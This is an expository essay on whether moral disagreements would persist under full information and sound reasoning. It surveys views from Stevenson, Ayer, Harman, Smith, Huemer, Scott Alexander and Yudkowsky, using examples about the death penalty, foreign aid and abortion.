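# Whether Moral Disagreement Dissolves with More Knowledge

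## What makes a moral disagreement real

People disagree morally when they hold opposed convictions about what is right or wrong, good or bad. Within a single country people argue over capital punishment, euthanasia, abortion and eating meat, and some societies have accepted practices, such as infanticide, that others condemn. Philosophers have drawn conclusions from such disagreement since antiquity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) opens with Sextus Empiricus, who observed that one person thinks bad what another thinks good and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. Any such conclusion depends on where the opposed convictions come from and whether they would remain if the people who hold them knew more and reasoned better.

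Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about the death penalty. Ann supports executions because she believes that each one prevents two murders, while Ben opposes them because he believes that each one prevents none. They both follow the rule that executions should be supported if each one prevents more than one murder, and otherwise opposed, because an execution itself takes a life and they want a net saving of lives. Either would change position if they accepted the other's estimate.

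So their verdicts differ even though they share the same values, at least on this matter. The cause is a factual disagreement, a difference over how the world is, including what an action would cause. Someone who heard only their verdicts would have evidence only of an apparent moral disagreement, meaning opposed moral verdicts whose source no one has yet examined.

Public argument over executions sometimes takes this form. Verdict's *Narrow Debate About the Death Penalty* (2020), a legal commentary written when the United States government resumed executions after seventeen years, remarks that supporters and opponents seem to agree on how to assess the death penalty, even though they disagree passionately about it. The case of Ann and Ben shows only that a disagreement can take this form. How many real disputes do so is an empirical question.

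### Fixing the facts

The example suggests testing whether two people's verdicts still differ when both have the same facts. The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson stated a version of this test in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937). He asked whether two people could completely resolve an ethical dispute by empirical means if each used those means exhaustively, consistently and without error. He answered that they could in some cases but not in others.

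Stevenson used a non-moral case to illustrate a dispute that facts can settle. One person wants to go to the cinema and the other to the symphony. The first points out that Greta Garbo is in the film, the second that Toscanini is conducting an all-Beethoven programme, and either fact might change what the other person wants. To illustrate a dispute that facts cannot settle, Stevenson imagined two people arguing about a public dole, one sympathetic by nature and the other cold. Even if they discovered every consequence of the dole, one might still call it good and the other bad, because their disagreement did not come from their factual beliefs. In another version, one man is poor and unemployed, the other is rich, and they disagree out of self-interest.

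Applying the test to only one set of facts can miss a difference in values. Suppose Dora would accept executions only if each prevented more than three murders. If the true number is zero, Ann and Dora both oppose executions, and if it is five, they both support them. Their verdicts differ only when the number is two or three. Using the true facts shows whether this particular dispute would survive. To learn whether two people have the same values, one has to vary the facts and check whether their verdicts always match, as Ann's and Ben's do.

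Carl supports executions because he thinks murderers deserve to die, and he would support them even if they deterred nobody. *Desert and Deterrence*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, similarly separates arguments over capital punishment that appeal to moral intuitions from those that concern deterrence. Other people hold the opposite view to Carl's and would think execution wrong however many murders it prevented. Davis, in *An Alternative to Relativism*, suggests that this dispute is likely to last, because thoughtful people might not agree on whether the death penalty is immoral *even when* it deters, however much information they had.

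Ann and Carl give the same verdict today but value different things. An execution has instrumental value for Ann, who values it for what it brings about, while the punishment of a murderer has terminal value for Carl, who values it for its own sake. New information about deterrence can therefore change Ann's verdict but not Carl's. If *d* turns out to be zero, Ann will join Ben in opposing executions and Carl will still support them. If *d* turns out to be two, all three will support executions, though Carl's reason will still differ from Ann's and Ben's. People can thus agree on a verdict without sharing the same values, even when they all have the facts right.

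Argument might still change Carl's mind. He may have reasoned badly about desert, or never asked whether his view of it fits his other beliefs. Settling the facts removes one source of error, but philosophers who ask what would remain of a dispute usually imagine removing others as well.

### Ideal conditions and extrapolation

Ideal conditions are the circumstances, such as full information and sound reasoning, in which moral views are supposed to be free of error. A radical disagreement is a moral disagreement that would persist under them. Davis calls such a disagreement "deep" and defines it more exactly than most. No party to it may have a cognitive shortcoming, which includes being unaware of a relevant consideration, making a slip in logic, having a lapse of memory or attention, and weighing evidence with bias. All parties must also know for certain that none of them has such a shortcoming.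 The truth of the disputed belief does not count as a relevant consideration. If it did, whoever was wrong would automatically be unaware of something relevant, and deep disagreement would be impossible by definition.

Other definitions require less. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* defines a disagreement as "fundamental" if it would persist among people who are at least rational, willing to adjust their views to new evidence, and fully informed of the relevant non-moral facts. Lyreskog, Wilkinson and Atuire (2025), in *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement*, use "radical" more broadly. They include persistence under ideal conditions among seven marks of a radical disagreement, alongside emotional intensity, growing polarisation and social disruption. The last three describe how a quarrel goes, and a quarrel like Ann and Ben's could also be heated.

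Philosophers do not agree on what counts as a shortcoming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two contested examples. Some philosophers count too little systematic reflection as a shortcoming, and their remedy is close to reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit each other. But descriptions of that method are vague, and philosophers dispute whether to use it at all. Many also treat the influence of emotion on a moral view as a distortion, while others think emotion sometimes helps people see what matters. The entry concludes that confident estimates of how much disagreement is radical look premature until such points are settled, which seems right. In Stevenson's example, the cold man's dispute about the dole is radical if he is merely cold, but it may not be if his coldness is a failure to take in what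 poverty is like.

Extrapolation means working out what a person would value or judge under ideal conditions. It looks easy for Ann because the example gives her rule and only one number needs correcting. Real people seldom judge by a rule with a threshold. They may also lack introspective access to the processes that do produce their judgments, meaning that they can't know those processes by looking inward and would have to infer them from what they say or do.

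### Four cases

Two people may agree or disagree now, and they may agree or disagree after extrapolation, which gives four cases. In the examples with Ann, Ben and Carl, executions in fact deter nobody, and all three would keep their present values under ideal conditions.

| | Agree after extrapolation | Disagree after extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| **Disagree now** | Factual disagreement: Ann and Ben on executions | Radical disagreement: Ben and Carl on executions |
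| **Agree now** | Lasting agreement: pain is bad | Illusory agreement: Ann and Carl on executions |

Disagreements like Ann and Ben's also occur outside criminal law. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether people's values will converge in the long run, mentions two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects on society. Disagreements caused by mistakes in reasoning are similar, since they may disappear once the person who made the mistake corrects it.

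Ben and Carl's disagreement is radical only under the assumptions just made. If each execution had prevented two murders, Ben would have sided with Carl, and their dispute would have ended without either of them changing his values.

The usual candidates for lasting agreement are the views that pain is bad and that parents have a responsibility to look after their children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that these views are almost universally accepted, at least among ethicists. Their place in the table is a reasonable guess, because nobody has worked out what people would actually believe if they knew more.

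Illusory agreement, the least familiar of the four, is present agreement between people whose values would give different verdicts if followed further. Ann and Carl could campaign together for years and discover the difference only when a convincing study of deterrence appeared. Forethought's example concerns two theories of what makes a life go well. According to hedonism, only pleasant experience counts in the end, while according to the other theory, what counts is the satisfaction of a person's preferences. Supporters of either theory favour good physical health, though neither theory treats health as good in itself. Given much greater power to shape lives, a hedonist might aim at something like undifferentiated bliss with few preferences left, which supporters of the other theory would rate poorly.

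Any movement between the left and right sides of such a table is a claim about convergence, which means different people arriving at the same moral view, either in history or under extrapolation.

### What the parties are disagreeing in

So far this report has used "disagreement" to mean opposed verdicts. Philosophers differ over what a moral verdict is, so they also differ over what makes two verdicts opposed.

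Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels. For a realist, a moral disagreement is a conflict of beliefs. If Jane thinks eating meat is wrong and Eric denies it, they cannot both be right, just as they could not both be right if they disagreed about whether the Earth is more than four thousand years old. On this account, Ben and Carl hold incompatible beliefs about executions, and if the question has an answer, at least one of them is wrong.

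Relativists hold that the truth of a moral judgement depends on a set of standards, which may differ from one person or society to another. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, compares "wrong" with "tall". George may be tall for a man but short for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall without a comparison. Likewise, an act may be wrong in relation to one morality but not another. Harman sets aside cases that only look relativist. One ought to drive on the left in England and on the right in France, but both rules follow from the single principle that one ought to drive on the side set by law and custom.

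An old objection to relativism is that it implies that people in real moral disputes don't actually disagree. Harman illustrates it with a proposal that the philosopher Richard Brandt made and later gave up. On that proposal, a speaker who calls an act wrong means that he himself would feel bound to refrain from it if he were "normal, impartial, and fully informed". When Ben and Carl argue about whether an act is wrong, then, each is describing how he himself would feel under ideal conditions. If they would feel differently, both statements are true and don't contradict each other. This is hard to accept, since Ben and Carl plainly mean to contradict each other. Some relativists reply that the opposition is between their attitudes. Others hold that Ben and Carl do affirm and deny the same claim, but that its truth varies with the standards of whoever is assessing it.

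Non-cognitivists take moral judgements to be attitudes, such as approval or desire, rather than beliefs. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer defended a stark form of this view in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He held that telling someone "you acted wrongly in stealing that money" states nothing beyond "you stole that money"; the added words work like a tone of horror. Ayer accepted the consequence that people never strictly dispute about values. He thought they argue instead about motives, effects and circumstances, hoping that an opponent who gets these right will come to feel as they do. With an opponent like Carl, who could grant Ben every fact and remain unmoved, people eventually have nothing left to argue about and tend to resort to abuse.

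Stevenson was also a non-cognitivist, but he thought that people who differ in attitude really do disagree. In the 1937 paper he called this disagreement in interest, which occurs when one person favours a thing, another opposes it, and neither is content to leave the other's interest as it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives his later example of a union and a company arguing over wages. The two sides may differ about the cost of living and the company's profits, but the ethical issue remains open as long as they want different things, even if they settle those questions. It closes when they come to want the same thing, even if they still dispute some of the facts. Stevenson thought persuasion could continue after facts had failed to resolve a disagreement. The sympathetic man may describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the cold man's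 temperament changes. Stevenson did not consider this a rational method, but he saw no reason to scorn it.

These accounts differ less than one might expect about Ann and Ben. Both realists and non-cognitivists can accept that opposed moral convictions usually come with opposed desires and are often caused by different beliefs about consequences. They disagree about Ben and Carl, which is why the extent of radical disagreement matters to both.

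Realists have the most obvious stake in this question, since most of them want moral facts to be knowable. David Wiggins stated the natural expectation: "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence." Widespread disagreement that survived the most favourable circumstances would count against this kind of realism. Hassan notes that many philosophers go further and hold that if there are any fundamental moral disagreements, realism is false. A realist can reject that demanding standard by claiming only that some moral facts are knowable.

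A relativist like Harman, by contrast, needs some moral disagreements to persist after people correct their errors, because he claims that conflicting judgements can both be fully correct only where neither rests on a factual mistake, bad reasoning or some other distortion. Davis points out that shared standards would not guarantee agreement, because two people who accept the same basic principles may still disagree about what follows from them.

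For non-cognitivists, what makes a moral disagreement real determines how far argument can resolve it. Stevenson held that empirical inquiry brings ethical agreement only to the extent that the disagreement is rooted in belief, and he saw little reason to think that all ethical disagreement is.

Whether people would converge is a separate question from what their convergence would prove. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, a post on an online forum, illustrates this with two pairs of imagined philosophers. In the first pair, a realist and a Kantian anti-realist both expect all humans to reach the same moral ideals after a certain sort of reflection, and disagree only about whether that would make those ideals *true*. In the second, a realist and a follower of Hume both expect human values never to converge, but the realist thinks one set of values is correct anyway.

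## The view that moral disagreement would disappear with knowledge

Moral realists who think that radical disagreement would damage their position usually reply that there is little of it. Smyth (2021) observes that almost every prominent realist who has written on the problem attributes many moral disagreements to different beliefs about non-moral facts. On this view, Ann and Ben's quarrel over executions is typical, and most people who seem to have different values would agree if they corrected their mistakes. The view can be right even if a few disputes never end. As Hassan notes, realism could survive a permanent disagreement over whether to give 20% or 30% of one's salary to charity.

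### What could be going wrong

The case for this view starts with errors that can cause moral disagreement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects from several philosophers. Richard Boyd pointed to mistaken factual beliefs, which cause the disagreement between Ann and Ben. People can also overlook each other's circumstances. If one society accepts polygamy and another condemns it, both judgments may follow from shared principles, provided conditions in the two societies differ enough. J. L. Mackie, who denied that there are moral facts, noted this possibility but played it down.

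Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau blamed moral disagreement on self-interest. People resist moral views that make them, or something they want to do, look immoral. A man who enjoys steak has a motive to find the arguments against eating meat weak, while few people have a comparable motive when they measure the boiling point of mercury. This would help to explain why there is more disagreement in ethics than in the sciences. It also suggests that the man would move towards his opponents' view if he could weigh the arguments with nothing to lose. Nagel could say that self-interest had distorted the judgement of Stevenson's rich man, his poor man, or both.

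Prejudice works in a similar way. Someone who condemns fraud but excuses it when the victims belong to a group he despises would have to drop the exception once he lost his prejudice. He would then agree with people who had never made the exception.

A failure of imagination is harder to classify. A voter may know that some prisoners spend years in solitary confinement without taking in what those years are like. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, the philosopher Michael Smith (2024) borrows Bernard Williams's standard that people are open to rational criticism for not wanting something they would want for its own sake after vividly imagining it. By this standard, Stevenson's cold man has made a mistake if a vivid picture of poverty would make him more sympathetic. Stevenson himself did not count such persuasion as rational.

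David Brink emphasised a lack of systematic reflection as a source of moral disagreement. Many people hold a general principle alongside judgements about particular cases that contradict it, because they have never compared the two. Working through these conflicts would rule out many of the positions people now hold, and with fewer positions left, more people should agree. This last step is weak, because two people can each reach reflective equilibrium without reaching the same view. Philosophers have done more of this reflecting than most people, and they still disagree.

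In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that non-religious ethics was at an early stage, rather like natural science before the scientific revolution. He wrote that belief in God had prevented the free development of moral reasoning, and that open disbelief by a majority was very recent. More time and freedom might bring agreement, as they have in mathematics. Parfit claimed only that nobody could yet predict whether this would happen, so his argument gives a reason not to despair of agreement but little evidence that people will reach it.

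These errors are all real, and together they account for many disputes. But listing them can't show that correcting them all would end disagreement. Correction can even divide people, as accurate figures on deterrence would divide Ann and Carl. Defenders of the view may also be tempted to lengthen the list whenever a disagreement survives, until disagreement itself counts as an error. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) describes the extreme case, in which people count as having deliberated properly only if they reach certain approved conclusions, so that convergence is guaranteed by definition.

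### Smith's argument from history

Smith avoided this trap in *The Moral Problem* (1994), where he argued that history gives positive evidence of convergence. Without specifying what a fully rational person wants, he described one as having no false beliefs, having every relevant true belief, and deliberating correctly. Correct deliberation includes using one's imagination, choosing effective means, being free of depression and apathy, and caring that one's desires form a coherent and justified whole.

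Two people can have coherent, well-informed desires and still want very different states of the world. Smith nevertheless claimed that all fully rational people would want the same things, because he wanted morality to be objective. If each person's own desires settled what was desirable, moral claims would be true only relative to a person. He therefore held that something is desirable only if every fully rational person would desire it.

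Fully rational people could still have different tastes. Smith prefers beer to wine, and he treats such preferences as part of a person's circumstances. He can agree with a wine drinker that anybody who prefers wine has a reason to visit a good wine bar. Ideals don't depend on a person's preferences in this way. Sobel quotes the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but would happily eat it if he came to like it. Gibbard also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he someday wants to be. Fully rational people would have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then agree in all their ideals. Sobel points out that this requires agreement on far more than morality, since some people treat dressing fashionably as an ideal for themselves without thinking that others are wrong to ignore it.

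Smith's evidence for expecting so much agreement runs as follows.

1. Moral argument tends to bring people to agree. Disputes over workers' rights, women's rights and democracy once looked as stuck as present disputes do, and argument helped to end them. Slavery is the case that writers on the subject cite most readily.
2. The best explanation of this tendency is that people are converging on moral truths, which Smith called "extremely unobvious" and which he thought people could know by reasoning alone.
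3. There are such truths only if the desires of fully rational people would converge.
4. Fully rational people would therefore probably converge, and disputes that now look hopeless would end among them.

He added that the deadlocked disputes distract from how much people already agree. People share words such as "cruel" and "brave", which both describe and evaluate, and they could hardly share them if their attitudes were not already similar. When a dispute does seem stuck, it is often because one party has reasoned poorly.

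This view depends mostly on the claim about the best explanation. A dispute that ended through argument would be evidence about fully rational people only if the losing side changed its mind because the arguments were good.

### Other things that make people agree

Sobel doubts that facts and logic usually produced moral consensus in the past. Much of the argument that led to it, he says, contained errors of both kinds. Speakers often succeeded for reasons other than the strength of their case, and often addressed people who were badly placed to object. Many spoke to people who already shared their upbringing and moral vocabulary, and argument may then only help people notice that they agreed all along. Smith needed cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic.

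Sobel also finds a conflict between Smith's use of history and Parfit's hope for secular ethics, which Smith endorsed. If religion held moral reasoning back, then much of the past argument that led to agreement relied on religious authority. Fully informed people would not reason that way, so those agreements are poor evidence of what they would conclude. An optimist therefore can't easily claim both that moral inquiry has barely started and that its record is encouraging.

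Hassan develops the list of rival causes, which includes the fear of standing out. In an experiment M. A. Sherif published in 1936, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that seemed to move. Their reports of the movement differed widely at first but converged when they had to describe what they saw to the group. People may have still more to fear from dissenting about morality, because others judge their character by it. Another cause is pressure from rulers. From the seventh century, non-Muslims under Islamic rule paid a special tax in return for legal protection, so converts saved money at once. Hassan suggests that later generations came to sincerely hold the norms their ancestors had a financial motive to accept.

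Forethought gives a more recent case. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressured it intensely to stop. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage, and today most Mormons disapprove of it. Federal power caused much of this change, but someone who compared only opinions before and after would see an entrenched moral disagreement give way to agreement.

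Slavery is a mixed case. Forethought notes that many countries gave up slave trading and slave ownership because Britain pressed them to. This explains how abolition spread but not why British opinion had turned, and argument may have had a large part in that. Still, if dozens of countries followed Britain, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached the conclusion by its own reasoning.

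Sobel and Hassan show that past agreement does not support Smith's conclusion until historians have worked out what caused it. They have not shown that reason played a minor part in moral history. Hassan grants for the sake of argument that moral views have grown closer, and he mostly describes what could have caused this.

Smith has abandoned the original argument. Thirty years after the book, he wrote that the route it took "leads to a dead end". He still defends an objective morality grounded in what people would desire if their desires were immune to rational criticism, but he now argues for it by starting from what it is to be an agent.

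### Huemer on the direction of moral change

A realist can reply that fear and force might explain any single agreement, but not why so many agreements go in the same direction. Brink noticed that when informed reflection changed people's attitudes to practices such as slavery, the change was almost always from approval to disapproval. The American philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) built a full argument on this pattern in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*.

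Huemer uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that recognises the moral equality of persons, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. He documents a long movement towards it. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 in recent times. Slavery, which Aristotle defended, is now illegal in every country. By modern standards, no country was a genuine democracy in 1800, but about half were when Huemer wrote. Some of these figures measure behaviour rather than belief, but he also cites changes of opinion. Respected men once fought duels over insults, and well-known nineteenth-century writers praised war for making people strong.

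Huemer then argues that the usual non-realist explanations fail. Biological evolution is too slow to explain changes such as the end of American segregation laws in the 1960s. Appealing to "culture" doesn't explain why so many cultures moved in the same direction for centuries. Local causes can explain single events, such as Lincoln issuing the Emancipation Proclamation to help the Union win the Civil War. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if unrelated local causes had ended slavery everywhere and had also spread women's suffrage, democracy and the abolition of torture over the same few centuries.

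Huemer's own explanation relies on reformers who see slightly further than their contemporaries. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, because tolerating atheists was too far from the norms of his culture. Huemer thinks that such reformers tend to reason better than the defenders of existing norms and to hold more influential positions, so they shift opinion a little and the next reformers start from there. He claims that if moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is unjust, then people were likely to recognize this and abolish it. He does not suppose that injustice itself exerts a force on lawmakers.

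The argument depends on whether the beliefs really have become more accurate. People today judge the past by values that the same history gave them, so they would probably see progress whichever way opinion had moved. As Forethought puts it, it is trivial that values have moved towards modern values. Huemer's best response is that liberal views are coherent and run against the biases we would expect evolution and group loyalty to produce, which suggests that people reached them by thinking.

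Before the paper was formally published, the blogger Scott Alexander answered the argument with a dialogue between two invented characters in *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015). The sceptic, Berenice, points out that powerful men in France, Russia, China and Nigeria all wear neckties, yet nobody concludes that neckties are objectively correct, because these countries copied the fashion. Likewise, India did not arrive independently at a parliamentary democracy resembling Britain's. Berenice adds that a philosopher in 1750, looking back on three centuries of European conquest, could have argued that history was moving towards colonialism and that colonialism must therefore be right.

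Berenice's own explanation is wealth. She quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that national values vary along two main factors, one of which closely tracks average national wealth. This factor rises as nations grow richer, and jumps when their wealth suddenly jumps. A single cause would remove the coincidence that troubled Huemer. He had considered a gene that makes people liberal when their society is prosperous, but found no reason why evolution would have produced one. Berenice replies that we don't need such a gene to explain the change, just as we don't need one to explain why people take an aeroplane when they are in a hurry and a bus when they are short of money.

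She also suggests that people keep their principles most easily when breaking them would bring no profit. Slavery took hold in the part of the United States where cotton would grow, and people in the part where it would not found slavery easier to condemn. She predicts that people will come to respect animal rights soon after someone invents vat-grown meat. Alexander only sketches these possible causes and offers no test that would distinguish them from Huemer's. Still, they show that Huemer was too quick to think that only moral truth could explain a broad and coherent trend.

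Forethought offers three more possible explanations for the spread of liberal values, which overlap with Alexander's. These values may have spread in one contingent wave, and others might have spread instead if Germany had won the Second World War or China had industrialised first. Liberal values may suit post-industrial economies, in which case a different economy could favour different values. Or global trade and the fear of war may have given countries an incentive to conform. If any of these is the main cause, the trend does not show what people would conclude if they were better informed.

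Hanson's explanation has the same consequence. If people became more liberal because they became safer and richer, a poor and frightened person could learn every relevant fact and stay as illiberal as before. It may be right to exclude fear from ideal conditions because it distorts judgement, but the claim then becomes that people agree when they are comfortable and well informed, which is not what realists first claimed. Alexander comes close to accepting something like this new claim. At the end of the dialogue, Berenice allows that concern about harm may be the value that prevails whenever people are under no other pressure, but she still denies that this would make it objectively true.

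### Principles that began as rules of thumb

Alexander returned to moral disagreement in 2018 with an argument that relies on neither moral realism nor a theory of history. He claimed that most differences people call fundamental are matters of degree, and used foreign aid as his example. Some people say on principle that a country should look after only its own citizens, but support sending help abroad after a disaster. Others say that all human beings count equally, but few of them propose spending their own country's health budget on clinics in Africa. Alexander concluded that nearly everyone feels some pull towards both views, and that people's stated principles make them seem to disagree more than they do.

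Alexander (2018), in *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics*, explains where such principles come from. He thinks that many values began as heuristics, or rules of thumb, for problems too hard for most people to work out. Punishment is one of his examples. Every society has to deter people from harming each other, but very few people can calculate how. Anger at wrongdoers deters them tolerably well without calculation. People then explain their anger by supposing that a crime leaves the world out of balance until someone avenges it. Some come to believe that wrongdoers must suffer even if this prevents no crime.

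Ann and Carl fit this account. Ann still asks how many murders an execution prevents, while Carl has turned the rule of thumb into a terminal value. Alexander would say that they are reacting to the same problem at different stages and can understand each other better than they suppose. He also explains sexual purity as a rule that once protected people from disease, and says that about a tenth of the population in some cities had syphilis before antibiotics. People can also move between the stages. His great-grandmother, who was usually forgiving, became more vengeful after someone close to her was murdered.

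Some psychological research also gives this view some support. Conservatives usually express more respect for authority than liberals do. Frimer and colleagues, whose work Alexander describes, found that people who hear the word "authority" tend to picture a police officer or a military commander. When the researchers asked instead about the leaders of an environmental organisation, liberals became much more willing to say that members should obey. Part of the apparent difference in values therefore came from the example people had in mind. Alexander regards this research as preliminary and expects some difference between the groups to remain.

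Alexander's account shows how Carl may have come to value desert, but it doesn't show that Carl's underlying value is deterrence. Deterrence was useful to the people among whom the anger evolved, but Carl need not care about it at all. A value can start as a means to something else and become a terminal value, which new facts about its original use won't change. The first commenter on the essay similarly objected that Alexander assumes everyone shares the aims the rules of thumb once served.

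Alexander sees much of the difficulty. In an imagined exchange, one character calls punishment for its own sake the misfiring of an obsolete instinct. The other replies that love of Yellowstone National Park is also a leftover, from ancestors who needed fertile land, yet nobody wants to pave the park over. Alexander then extends the point to utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximize well-being. Concern for others may have begun as a way to win allies and status. If a useful origin discredited a value, it would discredit Ann's wish to save lives as well as Carl's wish for retribution, so learning where their values came from gives neither of them a special reason to change their mind.

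He also does not think that every difference is shallow. He has described about a dozen debates with a former partner over whether it is good to create additional happy people. They shared almost all their other views. Each came to understand the other's position a little better, but they got no closer to agreement.

### Whether being persuadable shows that values are shared

The blog post *Are There Even Any Value Differences At All?*, a reply to Alexander, goes further than he did. It suggests that the opponent of foreign aid who supports disaster relief may favour aid under conditions most people would accept, such as that it escapes corruption and that the money has no better use at home, and may dispute only whether those conditions hold. The post supports this by comparing two polls taken shortly before the United States struck Iran. Just 23% of Republicans favoured a strike in a YouGov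 poll, but only 27% opposed one in a CNN poll that attached a factual condition to the question. The post infers that most of these Republicans were divided over whether Iran was trying to build a nuclear weapon.

The polls came from different organisations and used different questions, so the condition may not explain the whole gap. If it does, then many people's verdicts depend on facts, but those people may not share the values of everyone else whom the same facts would persuade.

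A made-up case shows why the inference fails. Nadia thinks that helping a fellow citizen is worth twice as much as giving the same help to a foreigner, and Omar thinks it is worth twenty times as much. If a sum of money would cure either one citizen or ten foreigners, Nadia sends it abroad and Omar keeps it at home. Omar cares about foreigners and is open to evidence. If he learned that the money would cure thirty foreigners, he would send it abroad too. He differs from Nadia only in degree, yet whenever the number of foreigners is between two and twenty, they disagree even if both know all the facts. If their weightings would survive ideal conditions, that disagreement is radical.

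Persuasion can also work by changing what people value. Stevenson's sympathetic man hoped to do this to the cold man, and governments have done it to whole populations over a few generations. The resulting agreement is no evidence that people shared those values before. Varying the facts, which distinguished Ann from Dora, is a better test of whether they did. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* objects more bluntly that a realist who explains disputes away by appealing to shared values needs an agreement on values that does not exist.

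Stubbornness is no better a guide to whether a disagreement is fundamental. The reply to Alexander blames bias when good evidence fails to persuade, but then raises the possibility that refusing to reconsider is itself a value. Changing one's view of the world can mean losing friends and peace of mind, and people may prefer to keep them. Hassan's definition of fundamental disagreement excludes such people because it requires openness to new evidence. A believer who thinks that faithfulness forbids reopening certain questions would reply that this requirement already favors one side.

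## The view that morality is a computation nobody can read directly

In 2008 the philosopher Richard Chappell used an example of moral disagreement to criticise Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who was then blogging about the nature of morality. In the example, Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. Chappell took Yudkowsky to hold that Bob's statement is true if and only if Bob's own norms prohibit abortion. If they do, Bob has said something true, and Sally can accept it without giving up anything she believes, because her claim was about her own norms. Yet she plainly meant to contradict him. Since people do disagree about morality, Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky was not analysing morality.

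This is the old objection to relativism that Harman illustrated with Brandt's proposal. Sodoma (2023) explains why it troubles relativists in general. A moral disagreement seems to give people a reason to reconsider their views, and philosophers often assume that it does so because it indicates that someone is mistaken. But if one party to every moral disagreement must be wrong, conflicting moral systems cannot each determine what is required in their own context.

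Yudkowsky agreed that people have real moral disagreements, but he objected to Chappell's treatment of Bob's norms as a list on which "abortion is wrong" either appears or does not. On that view, Bob could hardly be mistaken about it. Yudkowsky thought of Bob's morality as a compact specification from which Bob has to work out particular verdicts, so Bob can get a verdict wrong and Sally can tell him so.

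### A specification and its outputs

Someone counts the pebbles in a rectangular grid and finds 19 along one side and 103 along the other. She now has enough information to work out the total, but she doesn't yet know it. She can go home and calculate that it is 1,957 without looking at the pebbles again. Yudkowsky thought that moral reflection often works like this. A man sees a slave being whipped, and it does not occur to him that slavery is wrong. Later he imagines himself in the slave's place and changes his mind, though he has observed nothing new.

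Some short specifications have outputs that nobody could reach by following them. A Turing machine is an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. If it has six states and two symbols, the table needs only twelve entries, and Yudkowsky estimated he could describe such a machine aloud in ten seconds. One of these machines stops after about 2.5 × 10²⁸⁷⁹ steps, leaving about 4.6 × 10¹⁴³⁹ ones on its tape. It would run for longer than the universe has existed. A person could memorize the table and still be wrong about what the tape will contain.

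Bob is in a worse position, because he doesn't know the table either. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a calculator that has no access to its own transistors and cannot print out the question it is always working on. Bob may likewise not know what his morality contains or what follows from it. The Turing machine illustrates only his ignorance of what follows. The claim that people are also ignorant of the contents is about human psychology and needs psychological evidence.

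Yudkowsky also used calculators to explain what a moral error would be. If a cosmic ray strikes a calculator and it displays 1,959 for 19 times 103, every part has still obeyed the laws of physics. The answer is wrong only relative to the question the user had in mind. If most of a hundred unreliable calculators displayed 1,957, that would be strong evidence for 1,957, but their agreement would not be what makes it correct. Similarly, Bob's verdict on abortion is wrong if it departs from what his morality actually implies.

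One reader noticed a weakness in this comparison. If nine out of ten calculators displayed 1,967, somebody could check the answer by counting the pebbles, but a moral verdict can only be checked against other moral verdicts. If most people's thinking had the same fault, further thinking might not reveal it.

### What "right" stands for

According to Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* (2008), replacing the word "right" with what it stands for would produce an enormous sentence. It would mention whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and a great deal else. It would also specify the arguments that would sway the speaker if she heard them. Her present values approximate the morality she would have after hearing them all, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". Nobody can write the sentence down, because it is too large and people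 who use the word don't know what the sentence contains.

In Yudkowsky's view, the word "right" still refers to the same thing when the speaker's desires change. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, he says, killing them would still not be right, even if the pill made him think it was. By "right" he means the computation he has now, and under the pill's influence something else would control what he did.

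He makes the same point with two calculators. One works out the sum of 2 and 3, so 5 is correct and 6 is wrong. The other works out what it will display when someone enters 2 + 3, so any number it displays is correct. If Bob's morality were like the second calculator, he could never make a moral mistake.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested to Yudkowsky that his view could be summarized as the claim that "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary because it turns a moral claim into a prediction about the speaker. Someone who says he should pull a child off a railway line is talking about the child. On Yudkowsky's account, "I should X" means that X answers questions such as what will save the speaker's people and how everyone can have more fun. Full information would help the speaker find the answer, but the fact that an informed person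 would act on it is not what makes it right.

A pill and an argument can both change what a person wants, but Yudkowsky needs only the argument to count as a correction. His solution is that a person's morality also contains the standard for what counts as an argument. So whether a moving description of poverty would correct Stevenson's cold man or merely change him depends on whether his own morality treats the description as a reason, and he may not know if it does.

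### How Bob could be wrong about abortion

Bob may have a fact wrong; perhaps he believes that fetuses are aware of the outside world when they are not. Correcting this belief would change only his instrumental values, much as better figures on deterrence would change Ann's view of executions.

Bob may also have decided what a person is while confused about consciousness. He talks about "the beginning of life" or "the human kind" to explain which beings matter. Yudkowsky suggests that if Bob were fully informed about consciousness, he would not have been tempted to define personhood in those terms. He would also state different general rules about what is valuable for its own sake, so more knowledge would change even the terminal values he professes. For Yudkowsky, a belief like Carl's in desert may also be a hasty generalisation, which Carl would give up if he met a valid argument that is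 hard to find, even though this belief looked like the point at which facts stop helping. The example assumes that a better understanding of consciousness would favour one definition of a person over another, but Yudkowsky doesn't show that it would.

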